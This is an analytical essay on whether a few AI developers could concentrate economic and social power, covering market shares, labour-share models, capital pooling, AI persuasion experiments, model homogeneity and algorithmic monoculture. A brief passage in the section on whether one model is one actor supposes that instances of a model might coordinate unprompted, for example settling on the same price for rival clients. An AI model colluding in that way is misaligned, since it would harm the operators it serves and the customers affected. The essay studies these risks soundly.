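*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) studied 30 prominent AI agents and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini at the end of 2025. The index leaves out products for a single field, such as legal assistants, which may use specialist models more often. But Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that many specialist models are adapted from general ones. A start-up that adapts GPT for lawyers through OpenAI's own service still depends on OpenAI.

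Imagine a thousand applications that each spend the same amount on AI. Model A runs 500 of them, model B runs 300 and model C runs 200. If all the applications had equal sales and competed for the same customers, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 1,000 × 0.1² = 10, which is about as competitive as a market can be. Measured by model, the index is

50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800

The model count matters more for the price of AI itself. In Cournot's model, each developer keeps a fraction of its sales equal to its market share after running costs. Together the three developers keep

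0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

or 38 cents of every dollar the applications pay them. A second thousand applications, divided among the models in the same way, would leave that figure unchanged. Competition between applications limits only what each adds on top, and a tax program doesn't really compete with one that writes hospital notes. A fourth good model would reduce the 38 cents, and so would routers that made it easy to switch, because developers would then have more reason to undercut each other.

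The number of models matters most for shared errors. A flaw in a model that 500 applications share could affect all of them at once, while a bug in one application's own code affects only that application. Drexler expected independent AI systems to review and test each other's work, but an application that writes contracts and one that checks them are less independent if both run on the same model, and the checker could miss the writer's errors.

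Neither number is enough to determine who has control. The thousand operators decide what their applications work on from day to day. The three developers can change the models, refuse certain requests or cut an operator off, so each has a veto over hundreds of businesses it doesn't own. Now suppose model B is open-weight and its 300 operators run their own copies. Those copies count as 300 AI systems, and B's developer can't alter or withdraw any of them. There are still three underlying models, but only two developers have a veto, and it covers 700 applications instead of a thousand.

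### Is one model one actor?

Suppose a landlord and a tenant each use an instance of Claude to negotiate a lease. The instances have the same training but different instructions and private information, and each tries to get a better deal for its own client. They are two actors in the negotiation, but if their training has given both the same idea of a fair rent, that idea will influence this lease, whichever side bargains better, and millions of others.

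Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies of one model may work together more easily because they are less likely to have conflicting aims. That is useful within a company, but it could also lead agents working for competitors to settle on the same price without anyone asking them to.

Drexler describes an argument that very advanced AGIs would behave almost as one because they would share the same knowledge, objectives and way of making decisions. Instances with different operators share much of their knowledge, but their objectives differ as long as they follow their operators' instructions. Researchers could measure how far they do so by pairing each of three models with each of ten operators' instructions and comparing how the thirty combinations handle the same business decisions. If the decisions vary mainly with the operator, it makes sense to count the instances as separate actors.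 If they vary mainly with the model, the operators have less influence over the instances than their separate instructions suggest.

The answer could also change suddenly. Instances that behave like separate actors today would become much more like one if their developer changed the model to favour the developer's interests, or if the instances began to coordinate without being told to. Counting them separately is therefore safest when no developer can change them all at once and they have no private way to communicate.

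### What would spread influence widely

Many independently trained models could spread influence more widely. For that to happen, specialized models would have to be clearly cheaper or better than the small general models that the leading developers also sell. Their makers would also have to train them without starting from a leading developer's model, and recover the cost before general models caught up. Some fields may meet these conditions, but it is unlikely that most will, because general models are getting cheaper.

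It is easier to imagine a few underlying models with many people in control of them. Operators would need to be able to switch to another model that is good enough for the job without losing their data or rebuilding their product. Developers would also have to be unable to redirect an operator's instances or cut them off at will. Operators who run open-weight models on their own hardware already have most of this protection, while those who rent a model would need contracts or laws to provide it.

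Under either arrangement, a company that controlled the router could still be powerful. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that orchestration could become centralised. If most requests went through one router, its owner could send the profitable ones to models in which it had a stake, and even a thousand independent specialists would depend on it for work.

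## How much of the economy would the leading suppliers capture?

Whether three models or thousands do the world's cognitive work, the companies that supply them will keep only part of what that work is worth. Customers will get some of the value, and developers will pass some of their revenue on to the companies that sell them chips, electricity and cloud computing. The developers' share of world income is the product of three fractions:

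developers' share = AI's share of output × payment share × retained share

AI's share of output is the fraction of what the world produces that comes from tasks AI does. The payment share is the fraction of that value that users pay for the AI. The retained share is the fraction of the payment that model developers keep after buying chips, power and cloud services.

Suppose AI produces half of world output, users pay 40 per cent of its value, and developers keep 20 per cent of the payments. Then

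0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%

AI developers would take 4 per cent of world output, which is about $5 trillion at this year's level. Suppliers of chips, power and cloud services would take another 16 per cent, and 30 per cent would stay with the firms that use AI and their customers. If three developers split their share equally, each would get about 1.3 per cent of world output. No company takes that much today, but it is too little to dominate the economy by income alone.

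These inputs are illustrations, and changing one at a time gives very different results:

| Change | Calculation | Developers' share |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces 10% of output | 10% × 40% × 20% | 0.8% |
| AI produces 90% of output | 90% × 40% × 20% | 7.2% |
| Users pay 10% of the value | 50% × 10% × 20% | 1% |
| Users pay 80% of the value | 50% × 80% × 20% | 8% |
| Developers keep 1% of payments | 50% × 40% × 1% | 0.2% |
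| Developers keep 50% of payments | 50% × 40% × 50% | 10% |

Developers' share of the economy is the product of three fractions, so one low value is enough to keep it small. Even if AI produced everything, but the other two fractions stayed the same, developers would get only 8 per cent. They would get 36 per cent with all three fractions at the highest values in the table, and 0.01 per cent at the lowest.

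### When automation lowers the labour share

AI can't produce half of world output without taking over much of the work people are now paid to do. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, has historically been between 60 and 80 per cent in developed countries. Whether automation lowers it depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to workers, firms use σ per cent more machines per worker.

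In a competitive economy with K units of capital and L of labour, the incomes of the two are related by

capital income / labour income ∝ (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, and the number of machines per worker doubles. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.5, capital's share falls to 20 per cent, because the price of using a machine falls by more than half. If σ is 2, capital's share rises to 41 per cent. Economists call capital and labour complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

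*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) uses hammers to illustrate how capital can complement labour. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers accumulate, they become cheap and hands become valuable. The paper cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which suggests that capital and labour have normally been complements, at least in the United States. That would explain why the rich could keep accumulating capital without taking an ever larger share of income.

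They expect advanced AI and robots to end this, because robots can use tools without human workers. Extra robots would therefore stay useful however many there already were, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100 per cent.

### What happens to wages

Automation can hurt workers even while capital and labour remain complements, because it changes which tasks need a human. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy made up of very small tasks, which differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do a fraction Φ of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. While labour is scarce,

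capital income / labour income = (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ) × (Φ/(1 − Φ))^(1/σ)

Korinek and Suh set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, the share of tasks automated at 60.8 per cent and capital at 4.6 units per worker, which gives workers 66 per cent of income. If the automated share jumps to 80 per cent and the capital stock doesn't change, their equations give 31 per cent more output, but wages fall by 56 per cent and the labour share drops to 22 per cent because the same number of people are crowded into about half as many tasks. If the capital stock instead grew 6.7-fold over the same period, the labour share would stay at 66 per cent and wages would almost quadruple.

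So wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
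| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Once machines can do everything, a worker earns the same as a unit of capital. In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. Nearly all of that growth comes from new capital, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

If some tasks always remain for people, faster automation can speed up wage growth, up to a point. With these parameters, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Below that rate, wages and output eventually grow at the same pace, so workers keep a steady share of income. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages keep rising but more slowly than output, so the labour share shrinks towards zero. Above 18 per cent, investment can't keep up and wages collapse. Workers' share of income would therefore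 depend on how fast automation proceeded and whether it eventually covered every task.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead, assuming that computers can eventually do all work with a finite amount of computation, that computing capacity grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. Under these assumptions, computers take over every task that growth depends on, such as producing energy or doing science. People may keep some of the other work, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, but nobody will pay them more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. Wages therefore stop growing with the economy, labour's share of income falls to zero, and the owners of computing power receive almost all income.

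The model's ceiling on the labour share could take more than a decade to fall to 50%. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. If each of four billion workers counted as 10¹⁶, computing capacity would have to grow 40,000-fold to bring the ceiling down that far. That would take nearly twelve years at 2.5-fold a year, a recent estimate for the growth of hardware available to run AI, or about seventeen years with the higher figure for the brain.

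Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, also finds that total wages can't end up lower than before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AGI and carry on as they did. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, because Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing capital. In their model, workers who left with no machines would earn just what they earn after the collapse. Today's workers rely on a great deal of equipment that other people own, so Restrepo's result protects them less than it seems to.

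Both models divide income between labour and capital, and capital includes much more than what AI developers own. In Restrepo's model, anyone can use the method for turning computation into work for free, so a developer that rented all its computers would earn nothing from having invented AGI. The labour share could therefore fall to zero without developers capturing any income.

### Tasks that AI can't do

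Some economists expect the tasks that haven't been automated to matter for a very long time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls them weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up only when machines can do the vast majority of these tasks.

If σ is 0.5 and software is 2 per cent of the economy, unlimited free software would raise output by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.02), or about 2 per cent. With the same σ, output would double if AI could do half the economy's work in unlimited quantities. The work AI did would then be so abundant that it had almost no price, and nearly all income would go to people doing the other half. AI's share of the value of output can therefore fall as AI does more, provided that people remain necessary for something important.

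Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fit a model of this kind to American data. They estimate that at the level of individual tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour, so the main benefit of automation is that rapidly improving machines replace slowly improving people. They then project the economy under three scenarios. With full automation, the labour share goes to zero and income explodes in about two centuries. If people keep a fixed set of tasks forever, the capital share goes to zero instead. In their baseline, the tasks left to people dwindle but never disappear, and capital keeps about a third of income, much as it does now. Explosive growth takes decades to arrive in every scenario. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change.

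Critics mostly accept the logic and dispute the timing. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects automation sooner and therefore predicts at least 30 per cent in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI executives to weak links. He cites two of Jones and Tonetti's more cautious results, that output would be only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might not be detectable until some time after 2100.

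The leading suppliers' share would depend heavily on robots. Korinek and Suh define AGI as AI that can do everything people can do, and Restrepo assumes that computers can control machinery. An AI that did all cognitive work but no physical work would leave many bottlenecks, including most building, nursing and plumbing. Workers in those jobs might do very well until machines could replace them. Laws can have the same effect as technical limits. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing even after full automation became possible, if society reserved enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people.

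### How far adoption has gone

People may keep doing tasks for years after AI becomes able to do them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting organisations to change how they work are separate processes, and that the last is usually slow. Electric motors took decades to transform manufacturing because owners had to redesign their factories before the motors were much use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

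Many firms have adopted AI, but with modest results so far. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70 per cent of firms were using AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, fewer than four in ten respondents reported any effect on their company's profit.

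Studies of single tasks find larger gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that customer-support agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour with an AI assistant. The weak-links argument offers one explanation for why such gains don't show up in the accounts, since a software company whose support desk works 15 per cent faster doesn't sell 15 per cent more software.

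These surveys mostly describe assistants that work with staff, and agents that replace whole jobs might spread differently. A new company could organise its work around agents from the start and take customers from older firms that never reorganised. Agents might also do much of the work of reorganising older firms. Still, most executives couldn't detect AI's effects in early 2026, so anyone who expects AI to produce half of world output soon has to explain why those effects would grow so sharply.

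### Customers, chip makers and landowners

Innovators have usually kept very little of the value they created. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that they kept about 2 per cent of it between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices.

His figure is innovators' profits as a share of the whole benefit, so it corresponds to the payment share multiplied by the retained share. That product is 8 per cent in the opening illustration. If it were 2 per cent, developers would get 1 per cent of world income even if AI produced half of world output. But the estimate is an average over many industries, and it leaves out the ordinary return on investment, which a developer that owned a trillion dollars' worth of data centres would also earn.

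Lower prices usually reach customers through competition between the firms that use AI. Suppose an insurer pays $100 in wages to handle a claim, and an AI service charges $40 to do the same work. The first insurer to switch keeps the other $60. Once its rivals switch too, they cut their premiums to win customers, and most of the $60 goes to policyholders. A firm that rivals can't easily copy may keep the saving for much longer. A hospital chain with the only hospitals in a region, or a delivery company with a huge depot network, could gain more from AI than the company that trained the model. AI developers might respond by competing with their own customers. A developer that sold insurance would collect part of the $60 as well as the $40.

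Developers then have to pay for hardware out of what customers pay them. Anthropic's accounts suggest that, for now, developers can keep a large share of their revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about 49 per cent of its revenue left after the costs of serving customers and of the computing power used to develop its models. After partner fees and marketing, it had 30 per cent left, compared with 20 per cent in the illustration. OpenAI is in a much weaker position because of its heavy losses.

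Chip makers could take a larger share while chips are scarce. Korinek and Suh expect computing hardware to earn very high returns at first, then the same return as any other capital once there is enough of it, though they say the adjustment may take a long time. The same should apply to electricity, since companies can also build more power plants. But a company with no rivals, such as ASML, can limit how quickly others build chip factories, so its returns may take much longer to fall to ordinary levels.

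Nobody can manufacture more land or minerals, so their owners have a better chance of lasting gains. Korinek and Suh model an economy in which a fixed resource such as minerals accounts for 10 per cent of income. Even in their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, because the shortage of minerals eventually limits growth and investment can no longer outpace automation.

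Trammell and Patel think natural resources will become important only much later. Their owners now get about 5 per cent of world income, and that share shows few signs of rising. The price of a typical American house still buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But Trammell and Patel expect the share to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the planet. Owners of especially useful sites could gain sooner, as oil-rich Gulf states already are by hosting data centres.

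### Four giant companies with tiny profits

Goldstein and Salib, who argue that AI is not a natural monopoly, describe a future in which AI developers have very large revenues but keep little of them as profit. In their scenario, world output grows by 10 per cent a year, from about $110 trillion to $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6 per cent of the economy, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Competition among them and from cheaper followers forces prices down until each has a profit margin of about 1 per cent, similar to an American grocery chain's.

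Each company therefore makes $100 billion, roughly what the most profitable technology companies make now. Since the four companies' revenue equals the whole 6 per cent, the payment share is 100 per cent, and the calculation is

6% × 100% × 1% = 0.06%

All four together would keep 0.06 per cent of world income. The investors who paid to develop AI would get poor returns, and Goldstein and Salib suggest that wealth might be more equally distributed than it is today. They don't claim that ordinary people would necessarily benefit, because a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain, perhaps in chips, could take the surplus instead.

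Goldstein and Salib also call these companies "immensely powerful" but say little about why. One reason might be how much money they would spend. A company with $10 trillion in revenue and $100 billion in profit spends $9.9 trillion a year, about 1.5 per cent of that future world's output. Its choice of suppliers and sites could enrich or ruin whole regions. Its customers would also depend on it for a large amount of work, and many could not replace it quickly.

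The thin margin would limit the company's use of that power. If it put 2 per cent of its revenue into a project that earned nothing, it would make a loss. Customers could also move to one of the other three if it treated them badly. The four would have far more power if they acted together, or if moving a customer's data and procedures to another supplier were expensive.

AI companies' margins may not fall as low as 1 per cent. Goldstein and Salib argue elsewhere in the essay that AI products differ in ways customers care about. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at code while another is better at maths. They use this to explain why several companies can survive, but a company whose customers prefer its product can also charge them more. Grocery chains have thin margins partly because they sell much the same goods. The scenario shows that a company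 can be very large and important without being very profitable, but it is a much weaker guide to what AI companies will earn.

### Larger pools, fewer decisions

Control of capital could become more concentrated than the AI industry itself. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) points out that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. The people who produce it, such as journalists and researchers, therefore struggle to earn a living from it.

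AI makes it easier for everyone to find valuable ideas in public information. If a thousand investors have an AI that can spot the same promising battery design in a scientific journal, spotting it gives none of them an advantage. The one who can build a battery factory next month gets most of the profit. Vincent and colleagues conclude that access to capital becomes the main constraint.

Until now, it has been unclear whether large pools of capital earn higher returns than small ones. Small hedge funds sometimes beat large ones, and small companies beat big competitors. Vincent and colleagues expect that AI will make large pools earn higher returns. Investors might then do best by combining their money and giving a few people or AI agents very wide authority over it. Each merger would make the next more attractive. In the extreme case, which Vincent and colleagues call a "capital singularity",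 a single actor could control most capital.

Trammell and Patel give a more concrete reason for expecting larger pools of capital to earn more, though their position paper has no formal model or new data. Some investments have fixed costs, such as the cost of examining a private company's technology, that a large fund can easily afford but a small saver can't. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, and small savers can't buy most of those companies directly.

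Faster growth would make this kind of advantage much more important. Suppose one pool of capital starts with 10 per cent of the total and earns 12 per cent a year, while all other capital earns 10 per cent, and everyone reinvests all their returns. After 30 years the pool has 16 per cent of the total. If AI triples both returns, to 36 and 30 per cent, the pool has 30 per cent of all capital after 30 years.

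AI could also help small investors. It could examine a private company for a fraction of what a team of analysts charges, or combine millions of small savings accounts into one large fund. Trammell and Patel see these improvements as competing with the trends that favour large investors, and they doubt the gap will close completely. Large investors also have reasons to spread their money. A pool with a single decision-maker can lose a great deal through one bad decision, and copies of one AI model might all make the same mistake.

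Savings can be pooled without concentrating ownership. Millions of people own index funds, though a handful of fund managers cast most of the votes attached to the funds' shares. If AI made it easy for savers to cast their own votes, many people could control even a very large pool. Control could become extremely concentrated, even with broad ownership, if savers let the fund's AI vote instead.

Large pools of capital also matter because they can own companies at every stage of the AI supply chain. In the opening illustration, developers keep 4 per cent of world output and pay 16 per cent to suppliers of chips, power and cloud services. An investment group that owned a third of each of these companies, without training any models itself, would have a claim on up to 6.7 per cent of world output before the suppliers' own costs. That is more than all the developers together would keep.

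## Could a few AI systems shape what people believe and decide?

An AI developer that earned only 1 per cent of world income could still have a large influence on what people think and do, through persuasion, everyday advice, or decisions that people and organisations hand over to AI. Persuasion is usually deliberate, but advice and delegated decisions can influence people without anyone intending it. If an accident of training makes a chatbot recommend renting over buying slightly too often, it will nudge millions of people towards renting, and its developer may never find out. Similarly, a bank that lets a model approve its loans passes the model's mistakes on to its customers. A developer could also bias advice or loan decisions on purpose, and outsiders might struggle to tell whether a bias was deliberate.

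### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion, covering 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with a control group, a model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

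Those experiments didn't compare AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

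| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours practising against the AI that beat them and studying what it would have said in their place. Their gap was measured within one experiment, so it isn't exactly comparable with the other rows.

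The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how much opinions shifted, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants who were given a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

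In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

Most of the effect on opinion wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers detected no effect on donations.

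### From a paid survey to an election

Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would discuss tax policy for that long without being paid. If a campaign persuaded a tenth of all adults to do it, average agreement across the country would rise by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points some months later. That might matter in a very close vote, although points of agreement don't translate directly into votes. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

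Voters hear from both sides, so if rival campaigns used equally good AI, much of the effect might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could leave the AI's supplier with the most leverage, because it could decide which positions its models will argue for. If a developer's model wrote excellent arguments for one party but refused to write them for the other, it could give the first party an advantage even if both had the same access.

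However, a group that the leading developers turn away can get a persuasive model elsewhere. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight Llama model and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of several draft replies. Its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The group could run something similar on its own hardware, which lowers the risk of a monopoly on persuasion but raises the risk of fraud.

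Data about individuals may give the large companies less of an advantage than people often fear. In the 2025 study, information about the participant added only 0.4 points to a model's effect. But the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts the 2025 result with a 2024 study by Matz and others, in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

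Attention is probably the scarcer resource. A campaign has to find people willing to talk, while ChatGPT's huge audience already brings it questions every week.

### Everyday advice

A chatbot can affect the political views of someone who asks it which pension to choose and doesn't expect to be persuaded of anything. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which chatbots shifted people's political attitudes even without instructions to persuade.

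Having several AI developers would help less if the leading models all leaned the same way, because their effects on society would no longer partly cancel out. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to 100 open-ended requests based on real ones, such as writing a motto or describing a product. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model and report detailed results for 25 models. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with scores close to 1 for the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated answers. Average scores between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, both began a sentence with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

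These scores overstate how alike the models are, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request explains only some of their similarity.

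The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues gave a similar request to 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. But time produced less varied answers than most of the 12 topics they tried, and many human writers would probably have picked a river too. Neither study collected answers from people. Wenger and Kenett did, and found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025).

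The models probably do converge, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. A user can get unusual ideas by asking for ten of them, but one who takes the first answer gets roughly what everyone else gets. Neither study measured whether models give similar advice about subjects such as pensions, and similar metaphors are weak evidence that they do.

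*AI as a Centripetal Technology* (Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies of whether AI makes people's work more alike. In a field study, Liu and others compared restaurants' social media posts in Italy before and after the authorities blocked ChatGPT in April 2023. After the ban, measures of similarity between the posts fell by 2 to 15 per cent, and customers engaged with them more. Zhou and others found that people's creative work became more alike with AI help, and that the effect reversed when they no longer had it.

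This is fairly good evidence that AI makes people's writing more uniform while they are using it. It is weak evidence about their opinions, because people can post text they don't believe.

### Does a second opinion help?

People can protect themselves by asking more than one model. Many firms could already do this, since they pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. A second model helps only if, when the first is wrong, it tends to be right or at least wrong in a different way.

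Kim and colleagues looked at 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. More accurate models tended to have more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap may come from the questions. A tempting wrong answer misleads people as well as models, and if the answer key is mistaken, good models will all appear to make the same error.

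Taking a majority vote among models can be worse than using the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

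Some pairs of models are much more independent than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to difficult science questions, as a share of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. The rate ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 per cent across the four pairs it illustrates. Users could therefore catch many mistakes by comparing one model's answers with those of a carefully chosen second model, but an ordinary user has no easy way to find out which pair to choose.

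People can also ignore advice, and they can do so more easily when they know the subject. The 2026 persuasion experiments provide tentative evidence of this. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Knowing that advice comes from an AI may not help people resist it much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

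### When ten lenders share a model

People can reject advice, but when a model decides a loan application, the applicant may have no say and can only try another lender. That helps little if the other lender uses the same model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm.

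Suppose there are ten lenders, and each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the applicants who would have repaid. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. If everyone on Earth were a good applicant and applied to all ten lenders, about one person would be left without a loan. If all ten lenders use the same model in the same way, they all reject the same people, and 10 per cent of good applicants can't borrow from anyone.

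Each lender makes the same number of mistakes whether the lenders' errors are independent or come from a shared model. An applicant needs only one offer and gets nine on average when the errors are independent, but with a shared model, most applicants get ten and the rest get none.

Real lenders would share some errors but not others, and even a partial overlap can shut many good applicants out everywhere. Suppose each of ten lenders wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good applicants, half because of a flaw common to all ten and half because of independent errors. The common flaw alone shuts 5 per cent of good applicants out everywhere, and the independent errors add almost nothing. The lenders might not notice the flaw, because they could have bought ten different products that share an underlying model.

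Nobody has to intend any of this. Each lender may have picked the most accurate model it could find.

Kim and colleagues ran a version of this test with real résumés. They simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm used the same model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent still got no interview. Some of those people were probably unsuited to the job, and competent human recruiters would have rejected many of them too. Still, using a variety of models didn't make the firms' decisions independent.

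### A better tool and worse hires

A shared model can also make decisions worse on average, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this for two firms that hire in random order, one person each, from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiters or a more accurate tool that gives both firms the same ranking.

For example, suppose one of three applicants is outstanding and the other two are ordinary. A firm's own recruiters rank the outstanding applicant first 60 per cent of the time, and the tool does so 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise the outstanding applicant is equally likely to come second or third. A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant is then:

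| | Rival uses the tool | Rival uses its own recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the tool | 42.5% | 50.5% |
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 40.5% | 44% |

Each firm does better with the tool whether or not its rival uses it, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5 per cent chance of hiring the best applicant, compared with 44 per cent if both had kept their own recruiters.

The recruiters do better as a group because the second firm's recruiters may spot an outstanding applicant whom the first firm's recruiters missed. If a shared tool misses that applicant, both firms are working from the same mistaken ranking. But a good enough tool makes up for this, and in the example, sharing it produces better hires once it is right more than 76 per cent of the time.

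### Do more people lose out?

Raghavan later became more sceptical of the case against monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether or not the employers share a hiring model, though sharing one may change which ten. More people go without a job only if each employer hires everyone above a fixed score and nobody below it, because the number of jobs then depends on the scores.

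The ten lenders work this way, and lending probably fits this pattern better than hiring does, since a bank can often make one more good loan. But if every bank rejects the same reliable borrowers, an eleventh lender with a different model could profit by lending to them, provided it could tell them apart from the people the other banks were right to reject.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one model makes all the decisions. A regulator could test a single model instead of ten, and one repair would help every applicant. They accept that independent models can bring more information to a decision, as in the hiring example. But a developer could keep much of this benefit by combining several models into one shared system, if this proved practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much overall welfare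 a similar hiring market could lose, and concludes that the risk doesn't seem grave.

These are reasonable answers to the claim that monoculture always harms applicants, but they don't reduce the influence of whoever maintains the model. If all ten lenders use it, a small change to how it treats irregular income could determine whether freelancers can get a mortgage.

### One document and a billion users

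After training a model on a huge body of text, developers shape how it behaves. Much of this later work starts from written principles, such as OpenAI's published "Model Spec" and Anthropic's constitution. A developer can use the principles to write example answers or to grade answers the model produces, and then train the model further towards the answers that fit the principles best. Businesses that build on the model and people who use it can add their own instructions, but only within the limits the developer sets.

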